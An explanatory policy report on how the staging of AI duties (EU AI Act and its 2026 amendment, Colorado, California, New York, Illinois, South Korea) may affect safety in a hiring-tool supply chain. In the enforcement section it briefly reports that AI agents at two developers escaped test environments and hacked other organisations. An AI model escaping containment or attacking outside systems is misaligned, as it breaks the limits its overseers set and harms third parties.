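# Does the order in which AI obligations take effect change safety outcomes?

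## What does it mean for AI obligations to take effect in an order?

Laws on artificial intelligence usually phase in their duties, so some organisations must comply months or years before others. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, is an example. Its duties for companies that build general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, began in August 2025. Its duties for AI used in hiring will begin in December 2027, a date set by an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The EU chose the later date because technical standards and the national authorities that will supervise the rules were late. But the order might also affect how safe AI is in use, because firms with different starting dates depend on each other's work.

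### Three firms and a hiring tool

The AI supply chain is the network of organisations that contribute to making and using AI. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) defines one organisation as upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI activities; the recipient is downstream. The paper uses public documents dated between November 2022 and October 2026 to trace relationships among about 9,700 organisations, including chip makers, cloud companies, data suppliers and users.

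Three organizations in such a network are enough to show why order could matter. A model developer trains a large language model and sells access to it. A software firm uses the model to build a résumé-screening tool, writing the model's instructions and deciding how the tool scores applicants, and sells the tool to employers. An employer buys the tool, enters its job requirements, sets a cut-off score and interviews the applicants who pass.

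The model developer is the upstream developer. The software firm is a downstream developer, a term that also covers firms that fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data). The employer is the downstream deployer because it uses the system in its own work. EU law has other names for these roles. According to *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026), the model developer is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, the software firm is the provider of an AI system, and the employer is the deployer. One company can hold several roles. OpenAI builds models and also runs a chatbot on them, so a staged law may apply to it in one role before the other.

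The table draws on Teichmann's account of who controls what and on *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026), which focuses on hiring software.

| Firm | Controls | Can see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training data, model design, built-in safeguards | Its own test results and the model's general weaknesses | The instructions and settings that later firms add |
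| Hiring-tool firm | The tool's purpose, its instructions to the model, the scoring method | The model developer's documentation and its own tests | The model's training data; how the tool performs at each employer |
| Employer | Choice of vendor, job criteria, cut-off score, human review | Its applicants and whom it interviews and hires | The vendor's algorithm and the model beneath it |

Some of the blind spots are technical. Each organisation in the chain can add standing instructions to the model but, as *Position is Power* (2025) points out, can see only its own. Others are commercial. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that suppliers may keep known risks confidential, or may not realise that they have created one. Some risks also come from combining several firms' components and appear only when the system is in use. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues,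 2025) adds that a downstream firm may be unable to reverse what an upstream firm has done. If the model developer updates its model and the tool begins to rank applicants differently, the software firm may be unable to restore the old behaviour through changes of its own.

An experiment on hiring suggests how much an upstream test can miss. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models screen résumés that suggested candidates of different races or sexes, with instructions to avoid bias. The models showed very little bias in a simple set-up. The researchers then added details an employer would supply, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps in interview rates of up to 12% appeared, favouring Black over White candidates and female over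 male candidates.

The tools now on sale may not show a gap that large. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four models on 210 résumés and found little or no name-based bias in any of them. They still treat readiness for use as a property of the whole configured system, including its screening rules, instructions and permissions. This seems the more reliable lesson of the two studies. A developer's model could pass an honest bias test, and the developer could still know little about what happens when a particular employer uses the model.

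This does not mean a legislature should bind the employer first. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer for US lawmakers, observes that upstream rules tend to be blunt and that deployers and users know more about actual use. But downstream rules put work on organisations that may lack the money or the incentive to do it well. An employer with four people in its personnel office is in a good position to notice odd rejections but would struggle to find out why they happen.

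### Four dates

People often speak of the day an AI law "comes in", as if there were one. The EU's duties for model developers have at least four. The EU adopted the AI Act on 13 June 2024, which fixed the text and let firms prepare. The application date, when the duties began to bind, was 2 August 2025. The enforcement date came a year later: the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce these duties, including with fines, on 2 August 2026. Models that were already on the market before August 2025 have a legacy exemption, a rule that spares existing products for a time, and it ends on 2 August 2027. (Entry into force, on 1 August 2024, is yet another date. It made the Act part of EU law, but most of the duties still had to wait.)

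Suppose one developer released a model in July 2025 and another in September. The September model had to meet the Act's duties at once, though the Commission could not fine its developer for almost another year. Article 113, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces in its amended form, starts the chapter on general-purpose models in August 2025 but excludes the article on fines from that date. The July model has until August 2027 to comply. The same chapter covers both upstream developers, so anyone who describes a law as "upstream-first" has to say which date they mean.

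A legacy exemption may have no fixed end date. Under the amended Act, a hiring tool that first reaches the EU market before 2 December 2027 stays outside the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly, and the software firm controls whether that happens. (High-risk systems are those used in listed sensitive areas such as hiring or credit, or as a safety part of a regulated product.) The exemption depends on when the first unit of that "type and model" was sold or put to use. A firm that sells its first copy in November 2027 can therefore still sell the same design to private employers in 2031 without meeting the high-risk duties. Tools intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030.

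### Ways of putting duties in order

One way to stage duties is by place in the supply chain. In the EU, model developers have had duties since August 2025, while those for hiring-tool firms and employers start in December 2027. Hiring tools belong to the same class as AI used in education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

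A legislature can also order obligations by severity of risk. Most of the EU's bans on AI practices it considers especially harmful took effect in February 2025, before any of its duties on models or hiring tools. A law could also phase in duties by firm size, for example by binding employers with more than 500 staff in its first year and smaller ones in its third. The EU's main dates are the same for firms of all sizes, though smaller firms get lighter treatment, such as lower ceilings on fines.

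A law can set different dates for different industries. The 2026 amendment moved machinery out of the AI Act's main requirements and into machinery law, where equivalent requirements must apply by August 2028, eight months after the requirements for AI used in hiring. A law can also set different dates for new and existing systems. Providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text must mark the output as artificial. Systems that came to market from 2 August 2026 had to comply immediately, while older ones had until 2 December.

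Most real timetables mix these methods, which makes their effects hard to separate. For example, a general-purpose model and a hiring tool differ in both their place in the chain and their risk class. If hiring tools led to bad outcomes between 2025 and 2027, the late start for downstream firms would be one of several possible causes.

### What would count as safer

Firms can file every document a law requires without changing their systems, so a claim that one order of duties is "safer" needs a measure of safety. An OECD study of how environmental authorities in ten countries assess their own enforcement separates intermediate outcomes, which are improvements in the behaviour of regulated firms, from final outcomes, which are improvements in the environment itself. Adding paperwork as the lowest level gives three levels of evidence for AI.

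Compliance on paper means the hiring-tool firm has written its risk assessment and the employer has posted its audit. Changed conduct means people work differently. For example, the firm tests the tool with realistic employer settings and corrects what it finds. Changed harm means fewer qualified people lose an interview because of their race, sex or disability. A safety outcome is a change in harm or, where nobody can count the harm directly, a change in how safely the system performs in tests.

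Even the lowest level can be hard to reach. New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires employers to get yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools and publish summaries. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite research that found only 5% of employers had posted the required reports, and an analysis of 116 filed audits that found missing demographic data and opaque methods. Neither figure shows whether the tools treated applicants fairly.

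Firms that do produce the paperwork may not change much else. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a workshop in which practitioners rated 14 compliance strategies by impact and effort. They rated transparency and human oversight favorably, but considered technical documentation, data governance and risk management low in impact and high in effort. These ratings are the opinions of one workshop rather than measurements of effects, but a firm that thinks a duty is useless has little reason to do more than the minimum.

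Better conduct may not reduce harm. Sharma and Molamohammadi give the example of a résumé parser, which turns a CV into structured data. The parser may show no bias by itself and still contribute to discrimination once a firm combines it with a particular ranking algorithm and cut-off score. Every firm involved may sincerely believe that it complies. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) explains that the problem is easy to miss because typically nobody in the chain can observe all the components and their interactions. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues, on theoretical grounds, that regulating one application or sector tends to push risk into areas with less oversight. In hiring, for example, employers might keep buying an older, exempt tool because the newer one that meets the duties costs more.

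The effects of rules are also hard to measure. Research published by the UK's Food Standards Agency found that regulators often struggle to link a change in rules to a change in behaviour, and that accident reports leave out near misses. According to the OECD, fewer than half of its members build benchmarks and performance indicators into rules when they design them. Rejected applicants are an especially poor source of incident reports because some do not know that software screened their application.

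### The question

Suppose a law will eventually require the model developer to test and document its model, and the employer to check the tool's results among its own applicants. Under an upstream-first order, the developer's duty starts in 2025 and the employer's in 2027. A downstream-first order swaps the dates. An all-at-once order starts both duties on the same day, which economists of reform call a big bang, as opposed to gradualism. The question is what happens to safety if the duties stay the same and only their order, or the gap between their start dates, changes.

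Swapping the two dates gives a clean comparison, at least in principle. Starting both duties at once is harder to compare because the result may depend on the start date. If both start in 2025, the employer's duty runs two years longer than under the upstream-first order. If both start in 2027, the developer's duty runs two years less. A difference in harm might then be due entirely to how long the duties were in force, rather than their order.

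There are also two periods to compare. During the interim period, when only some of the planned duties apply, firms face different rules under each order, so their conduct probably differs at least a little. Afterwards, the duties are the same whichever came first, so any lasting difference must come from something left over from the interim period, such as exempt tools still in use, contracts signed under the earlier rules, or experience that regulators gained. In practice, legislatures seldom keep the final set of duties fixed. Before its hiring duties had applied, the European Union postponed them by 16 months and altered some of the AI Act's other requirements.

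Order could affect safety in three main ways. It can leave a gap, in which a firm that could prevent a harm has no duty to do so yet. For example, a model may have passed its developer's tests while no rule requires the employer to check which applicants the tool rejects. Order can also shift burdens by moving safety work, cost or liability from one firm in the chain to another, as when a contract with the software firm makes the employer responsible for biased results. Finally, it can allow learning, in which regulators and firms use their experience of the first duties to improve the later ones. The EU cites this possibility in the opening recitals of its 2026 amendment.

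## In what order have the EU's duties started?

The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models started in August 2025, 28 months before those for hiring tools are due to start. The EU planned a gap of 12 months when it adopted the AI Act in 2024, and the 2026 amendment added the other 16.

### The timetable before and after the amendment

Most of the original dates below come from the first version of Article 113 of the Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*. The current dates come from the European Union's amending regulation and match the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The last row relies on the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). "Stand-alone" high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, are those not part of a regulated product such as a medical device.

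| Duty or power | Falls on | Date in the 2024 Act | Date now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on especially harmful practices | Sellers and users of AI systems | 2 February 2025 | Same; new bans, including one on "nudification" tools, from 2 December 2026 |
| AI literacy of staff | Providers and deployers of AI systems | 2 February 2025 | Same date, softer duty |
| General-purpose models | Model developers | 2 August 2025 | Same |
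| Naming of national authorities | Member states | 2 August 2025 | Same |
| Enforcement of the model duties | The Commission | 2 August 2026 | Same |
| Transparency, such as marking AI-made images | Providers and deployers of certain systems | 2 August 2026 | Same; 2 December 2026 for marking by older systems |
| A regulatory sandbox (a supervised test environment) in every country | Member states | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
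| Models on the market before August 2025 | Model developers | 2 August 2027 | Same |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in products | Providers and deployers | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | Providers and deployers | 2 August 2030 | Same |
| Older AI components of large EU databases, such as the visa system | Operators of those databases | 31 December 2030 | Same |

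"Upstream-first" fits this timetable only loosely, because the earliest duties fell partly on downstream firms. From February 2025, employers had to make sure their staff understood the AI they worked with, six months before model developers had any duties under the Act's chapter on models. The employers' duty was light, and the amendment made it lighter by requiring them only to support the development of their staff's AI literacy, without guaranteeing any particular level of it. The Commission reviewed the Act's bans in May 2026 and concluded that it was too early to assess how they were working, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

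The main duties of the software firm that sells a hiring tool and the employer that uses it will start on the same day. Those duties are in one chapter of the Act, and the amendment moved their start dates together. The EU's order is therefore upstream-first, with the model developer's duties starting before those of the other two firms.

Legislators gave their reasons for the original staging in the Act's preamble, which the European Commission's *Recital 179* reproduces. They wanted the bans early because they considered the risks unacceptable. They brought the model duties forward because the technology and firms' adoption of it were advancing rapidly. National authorities and the system for assessing high-risk products were meant to be working before August 2026, so the rules that set them up also started a year earlier. The 12 months between the model duties and the hiring duties were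 therefore also meant to give time to set up the institutions that would supervise the hiring duties.

### Why the high-risk date moved

The high-risk requirements are broad. For example, a firm that makes a hiring tool must train it on sufficiently representative data and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. Technical standards turn phrases like these into criteria a firm can test its system against. European standards organisations write the standards at the Commission's request. A firm that follows one the EU has officially published gains a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities assume it meets the matching legal requirement. A firm can comply without a standard, but must then persuade an authority that its own method is good enough.

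Neither the standards nor much of the guidance that might have substituted for them was ready by August 2026. The Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk on 19 May 2026, less than three months before the duties for stand-alone systems were due to start. It published draft guidance on reporting serious incidents in September 2025, after an August deadline, and had still not published the final version by July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

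National governments were late too. Each member state had until August 2025 to name a market surveillance authority, which checks systems on sale, and a notifying authority, which approves the outside bodies that assess some high-risk systems. Almost a year after that deadline, the Forum listed only five of the EU's 27 members as having notified the Commission of a contact point for the Act (Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania), and three more as awaiting a final national decision. An employer in one of the remaining countries might have had duties from August 2026 without knowing which office would enforce them.

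Legislators concluded that keeping the date would raise costs too much and put the duties at risk. They had some reason to distrust the earlier cost figures. Before the Act passed, the Commission estimated that compliance would cost a company at most €10,000, but by 2025 it accepted that several of its estimates might be too low, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing by the European Parliament's research service (Niestadt, 2026).

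### A conditional date, then a fixed one

The European Commission first proposed a different schedule from the one that is now law. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published that November, tied the start of the high-risk duties to the Commission's formal confirmation that standards or other adequate support existed. The duties would have started six months after that decision for stand-alone systems and twelve months after it for products. If the decision never came, they would have started on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for products.

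The final law made the proposal's latest possible start dates the only ones. This gave firms certainty but removed the chance of an earlier start if the standards arrived early. Under the proposal, if the Commission had confirmed on 1 December 2026 that the support was in place, the duties for hiring tools would have started on 1 June 2027, six months earlier than they will now.

Business groups disagreed on whether the duties should start on fixed dates or depend on when standards were ready. According to Niestadt, SME United, which represents small firms, wanted the start tied to standards and official guidance. Two telecoms associations asked for a full year after the standards were in place. The technology association CCIA Europe preferred fixed dates. So did Ireland, which called them essential for legal certainty in comments to the Council of the European Union, where national governments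 negotiate. Reed Smith's *EDPB, EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the EU's data protection bodies, which criticised the delay as a whole, also doubted that a moveable deadline was compatible with legal certainty.

That argument won. In March 2026, two parliamentary committees voted 101 to 9 for a joint report in which they rejected the conditional start as too uncertain and called for fixed dates, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut*. SCL's *European Parliament agrees position on AI Act changes* (2026) reports that the full Parliament took the same position later that month, citing predictability. Another argument for fixed dates is that companies help write technical standards, so a start date that depends on those standards would reward them for working slowly, at least until the backstop.

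The hiring duties will start in December 2027 even if the standards are unfinished. Legislators wrote only that the Commission should have the supporting measures in place in due time, and some of its deadlines are tight. Its guidance on how providers should monitor high-risk systems after sale is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first of those providers will need it.

Negotiators had hoped to agree on the amendment in April 2026 but were still arguing over the rules for products, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. They reached a deal in May, and the amendment took effect on 27 July, only six days before the original hiring duties would have begun. Until then, August 2026 was still the legal deadline. A firm could spend money on meeting a deadline that would probably disappear, or do nothing and hope that the negotiators finished in time.

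### A year of duties without enforcement

Guidance for model developers was also late, but in their case the EU kept the August 2025 start date. The main guidance was the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that explains how to meet the Act's duties, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. It was due on 2 May 2025, but the Commission published it on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began.

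The original Act included the year without enforcement, which applied to investigations as well as fines. The Commission's powers to investigate model developers are in a separate chapter that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* does not list as starting early, so they also had to wait for the Act's general start date in August 2026. During that year, the Commission could talk to a developer that ignored its duties, but could not fine it or use the Act's powers to demand its documents.

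Legislators noted in the Act's preamble that the bans could affect other proceedings, such as civil cases, even before full enforcement began. The model duties might have a similar effect, for example if a hiring-tool firm sued a developer for withholding documentation, although the preamble does not make that argument about models.

Most of the large Western developers signed the Code. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were on the Commission's list of signatories in August 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Developers outside the Code have the same legal duties as signatories and must show in some other way that they meet them. The Commission could once make the Code binding on everyone through a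 further legal act, but the 2026 amendment removed that option.

A signature is evidence of compliance on paper, but it does not show whether a developer tested its models differently after August 2025. One of the few first-hand accounts of the year comes from Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU and so has a commercial interest in the subject. His *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes supervision in that period as very cooperative, with developers free to prepare for what was coming. The preparation he lists is mostly legal and administrative: checking whether a model falls under the rules, drafting documents, appointing a representative in the EU, and signing the Code or finding another way to comply.

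### The first enforcement steps

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after the Commission gained its powers, its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, sent the first formal requests for information to model developers. It also asked developers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", about their additional duties, such as assessing and reducing that risk. Mätzler took the questions as a sign that the Office expected developers to have used the cooperative year to prepare.

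The Office also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers. The reporting channel could matter in the hiring example, because a software firm that cannot get adequate documentation from its model supplier can now report this more than a year before its own high-risk duties begin.

In October the Commission sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, after AI agents at both companies had escaped test environments and hacked other organisations. OpenAI had disclosed its incident in July, when the model duties applied but the Commission could not yet enforce them. By 6 December 2026, four months after enforcement began, the Commission had made no findings and had not opened a formal investigation. A spokesperson said that it had only sent the requests and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently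 assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Proceedings could open in December or slip to January, and a fine could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. But Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that the Act exempts research and that lawyers dispute whether it covers these incidents at all.

Staffing may limit what the AI Office can do. The 2026 amendment gives it more to supervise, including AI systems built by the same corporate group as their underlying model and systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. When the European Commission proposed a version of this expansion, it estimated that the new tasks would need the equivalent of 53 full-time staff, and that it could supply 15 of them by moving people internally. In the final text, legislators asked the Commission to give the Office adequate people, money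 and technical resources, but left the amounts to the EU's budget.

The expansion also means that supervision is further along for companies that develop AI models than for those that build on or use other companies' models. If OpenAI sells a chatbot that runs on its own model, the AI Office supervises both. If an independent software firm builds a hiring tool on that model, a national authority will normally supervise the tool and the employer that uses it. For many countries, that authority was still missing from the Commission's list in July 2026.

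### The case for the delay and the case against it

The case for waiting is that nobody can reliably meet a duty whose content is still unsettled. Without standards, two careful hiring-tool firms might test for bias in incompatible ways, and authorities in two countries might each accept only one of them. Firms could spend heavily on documents they would have to redo. The poor compliance with New York City's audit law suggests that starting a duty on time does not guarantee that firms will comply. According to Niestadt, the Commission estimated that the later dates would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, as part of yearly savings of up to €429.5 million from its whole proposal.

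The argument for delay is stronger for some systems than for others. Many AI-equipped products need an assessment by an approved outside body before they can go on sale, so a shortage of approved bodies could keep safe products off the market. Among stand-alone systems, the amendment's list of codes for approving outside assessors covers only biometric systems, such as facial recognition. The provider of a hiring tool checks its own compliance, so the only reasons to delay the duties for hiring tools are the missing standards and authorities.

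Not all of the duties depend on standards. Under the original timetable, employers would have had to tell job applicants when they used a high-risk system to help decide about them, which requires no technical standard. The EDPB and EDPS (2026), the board of the EU's data protection authorities and the data protection supervisor of the EU's own institutions, accepted that the Act had practical problems but insisted that simpler administration must not lower the protection of fundamental rights. Legislators delayed the whole group of duties, although the two bodies had asked them to consider keeping the original date for some obligations, such as transparency, and to keep delays as short as possible, according to AZOP's *EDPB*, a notice from Croatia's data protection authority.

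The delay leaves the people these systems assess with less protection. For example, if a hiring tool first went on sale in October 2026, its maker and the employers using it would have had high-risk duties from the first day under the original dates. The amendment delays those duties by 16 months, to December 2027, and because of the legacy exemption they may never apply to this tool. Discrimination and data protection law still protect applicants. Since July 2026 the amendment has also let providers and deployers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias where this is strictly necessary. An employer can use this provision to check its tool before the duties start, but is not required to.

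The harm the delay will cause is unknown, and the European Commission did not try to estimate it. The Commission carried out no separate impact assessment because it considered the changes technical and saw no policy options worth comparing. In its proposal, it also expected no change in the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because the amendment would not change which systems the Act covers or the substance of its requirements. That reasoning does not account for timing, since a requirement does not protect someone whom a tool rejects before the requirement applies.

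The EU could also have taken a middle course with hiring tools, starting the duties on time and enforcing them later, as it did for models. Employers could then have begun with the simpler duties while the standards were being finished. This would probably have worked less well than it did for models. A few large developers with legal departments could negotiate a Code and prepare under the supervision of one central office. Thousands of employers would have faced 27 national authorities, some of which did not yet exist.

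### How much of the order was planned

By application date, the model duties come 28 months before the hiring duties. Legislators planned 12 of those months, and delay added the other 16. For high-risk systems in products, they planned a gap of 24 months, and the amendment extended it to 36.

The order is different when judged by enforcement dates. Under the 2024 timetable, the Commission would have gained the power to enforce the model duties on 2 August 2026, the same day the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to begin. Model developers would have had a year's practice by then, but no firm in the hiring chain would have faced penalties under these rules before the others. The 16-month lead in enforcement comes entirely from the delay to the high-risk duties.

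The plan was upstream-first in a weaker sense, since legislators chose to start the model duties early because general-purpose models were developing and spreading quickly. They did not argue that safety would improve if deployers waited longer. When they lengthened the wait in 2026, they cited readiness and cost, and they did not change the dates for the model duties.

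## In what order have US states and Asian countries started theirs?

Colorado's 2024 AI Act set duties for both the firms that build AI for decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters and the organisations that use it, all due to start on 1 February 2026. After a postponement, a lawsuit and a rewrite, narrower duties are due to start for both groups on 1 January 2027. Elsewhere in the United States and in Asia, the order varies, and often nobody planned it, because separate bodies passed the laws years apart.

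### Colorado's two laws

Colorado's 2024 act was the first comprehensive AI statute in any US state. It required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026) lists impact assessments, risk management policies and disclosures to the state's attorney general among their other duties. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill but thought it too complex and wanted legislators to amend it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). In 2025 legislators failed to agree on substantive amendments and instead moved the start to 30 June 2026.

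The rewrite came seven weeks before that date. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had sued on constitutional grounds on 9 April 2026, and the US Justice Department had joined in support. On 27 April, a magistrate judge suspended enforcement at the request of xAI and the attorney general. Legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

The duties in Colorado's 2024 act seem to have been formally in force since 30 June 2026, because the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* dates the act's repeal, along with nearly everything else in the bill, to 1 January 2027. Lawyers usually describe the act as repealed before it took effect, as in ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The difference hardly mattered in practice. Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed that he would not enforce the original law over the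 summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026), and few firms would build a compliance programme for duties that the state had already voted to abolish.

The replacement removed most of the duties that would have made firms look for bias before a tool rejected anyone. It dropped the duty of reasonable care, the yearly impact assessments, the risk management policies, and the reports to the attorney general. The software firm no longer has to tell its customers how it evaluated its hiring tool, how it governed the data, or what it did to reduce the risk of discrimination.

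Most of the remaining duties apply around or after a decision. The employer must give notice that it uses such a tool and, within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, explain in plain language what part the tool played. The applicant can then correct wrong personal data and ask for a human to review the decision, though only as far as that is commercially reasonable. EPIC, a privacy group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the law exempts many of the industries likely to use these tools. Colorado changed the duties as well as their date, so a comparison of hiring outcomes before and after January 2027 will measure a weaker law than the one legislators passed in 2024.

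"Developer" in this law mostly means the firm that sells the hiring tool. A company that makes a component counts only if it designed, marketed or configured the component for such decisions, and not if somebody else built the component into a tool without its actual knowledge. A company that makes a general-purpose model and never mentions hiring would probably not count. Draft rules from August 2026 extend some obligations to "midstream" developers, according to Byte Back (2026), but Colorado's law mainly binds the second and third of the three firms in the hiring example.

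The duties of developers and employers depend on each other. A rejected applicant can ask for the tool's name and version and the kinds of personal data it used, but the employer only has to provide what it has received from the developer. The developer's duty to supply this information starts on the same day as the employer's duty, so an employer that rejects someone on 4 January may still be waiting for documents the developer did not have to provide until 1 January. The 30-day limit reduces this problem, and starting the developer's duty two or three months earlier would probably have solved the rest of it.

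Colorado's SB 26-189 applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027, however old the tool. A résumé screener that an employer bought in 2025 is covered from the first day, whereas the EU's legacy exemption could exclude the same product. Colorado's rule is better for applicants, and it gives firms no reason to rush a product out before the deadline or to put off improving it afterwards. Covering old tools is easier with requirements for notices and reviews than with requirements about training data, which could force a firm to rebuild an old tool.

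### The argument over 1 January 2027

Colorado Attorney General Weiser has to adopt detailed rules by the day the law starts. His office filed a first draft on 11 August 2026 and scheduled a hearing for 26 October, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. It issued a revised draft on 6 October. Firms may see the final text only weeks or days before they have to follow it.

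Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, asked Colorado to start the obligations at least twelve months after the final rules or to grant a grace period on enforcement. If the state did neither, the Chamber wanted it to stagger the dates so that the most important duties took effect first, and gave human review as its example. Attorney General Weiser's office had already offered to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adjusted. The Chamber replied that such a statement would not be binding and left the key terms undefined.

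At the hearing, technology, banking and other business groups also complained about the tight schedule, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. EPIC and two other advocacy groups pressed for stronger rules.

If the state began with human review, the Chamber's fallback would create a downstream-first order inside a single law. That order is attractive because human review can give a wrongly rejected applicant a second look straight away. But SB 26-189 requires a reviewer to have enough information to understand the tool's intended use, its important limitations and the principal factors behind its output. Much of that information has to come from the developer. If human review began in January and the developer's documentation arrived a year later, many reviewers would have little basis for disagreeing with a score.

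The court order may matter more than either side's preferred date. xAI has 28 days after the final rules to request an injunction. The order protects firms from penalties and investigation for anything they do up to 14 days after the court decides on that request, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). The order also covers any replacement law passed in the same legislative session, including SB 26-189.

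Colorado's law has a firm application date, but nobody knows when the state will be able to enforce it. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the suspension was still in place in October. If Weiser adopts the rules on 20 December, xAI could file as late as 17 January, and the court would then need time to decide. An employer that gave rejected applicants no explanation in the meantime would be breaking the law, but the state could not punish it for that, even later.

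Enforcement will probably be light once it begins. Until 2030, a firm that receives a notice of violation usually has 60 days to fix the problem before the attorney general can act, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, but only the attorney general can enforce the act, and legislators gave his department $46,190 and 0.4 of a full-time position for the first budget year.

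One provision requires the attorney general, from January 2028, to report each year how many enforcement actions and cure periods involved developers and how many involved deployers. Few official figures anywhere are broken down by place in the supply chain, so these reports could eventually help to show whether the order of obligations matters. However, they will count enforcement rather than harm, and the reporting duty expires at the start of 2030.

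### Frontier developers in California, New York and Illinois

Three states have passed laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

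California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

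Unlike the EU's rules, SB 53 has no year without enforcement, and the first public dispute about compliance came quickly. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI denied it. The dispute was possible because SB 53 makes a published safety framework legally binding, so outsiders can compare a company's conduct with its promises.

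New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses similar thresholds and starts on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to the Taiwanese news report *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), Illinois went further in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act of 2026 by requiring a yearly audit by an independent outside body, which SB 53 does not require.

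All three laws bind the upstream developer, but only California's came before the state's main duties on employers. New York City's audit law for hiring tools started three and a half years before the state's frontier duties are due to start. Since January 2026, Illinois employers have had to tell applicants about AI in hiring and avoid AI that discriminates. The governor signed the frontier act later that year. New York City and Illinois therefore started with downstream duties. Nobody planned this order. In New York, for instance, the city council passed the hiring law and the state legislature passed the frontier law.

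### California's rules on automated decisions

California's privacy regulator wrote the state's downstream duties under the consumer privacy act. They start on 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) compares the two in *A view from DC* and finds large differences in coverage.

California's rules apply only to businesses that meet one of three thresholds, such as yearly revenue of about $28 million or personal data on at least 100,000 consumers or households. Colorado's rules have no such size threshold and include non-profits. California covers a tool only if it makes a significant decision without human involvement, while Colorado covers any tool whose output affects the decision and is more than a trivial factor in it.

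Suppose a personnel officer sees the hiring tool's ranking, reads every résumé and can overrule the tool. The employer would probably have no duties under these rules in California, but would probably have some in Colorado if the ranking affected who got an interview.

Applicants whom California covers get more protection than those in Colorado. The employer must explain beforehand how the tool works and what happens to people who opt out, and it must generally offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a human who can reverse the decision. In hiring, the employer can refuse both if it uses the tool solely to assess ability to do the job and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. An employer that relies on this exception has a reason to test its tool, whereas Colorado no longer requires anyone to test theirs.

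### South Korea's single start date

South Korea came closest to starting all its obligations at once. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, a year after promulgation, for both model developers and companies that offer products and services built on AI. They must label generated content and tell people when a service uses generative or high-impact AI. High-impact uses include hiring and loan decisions, and companies that provide AI for these uses must also manage its risks and arrange human oversight.

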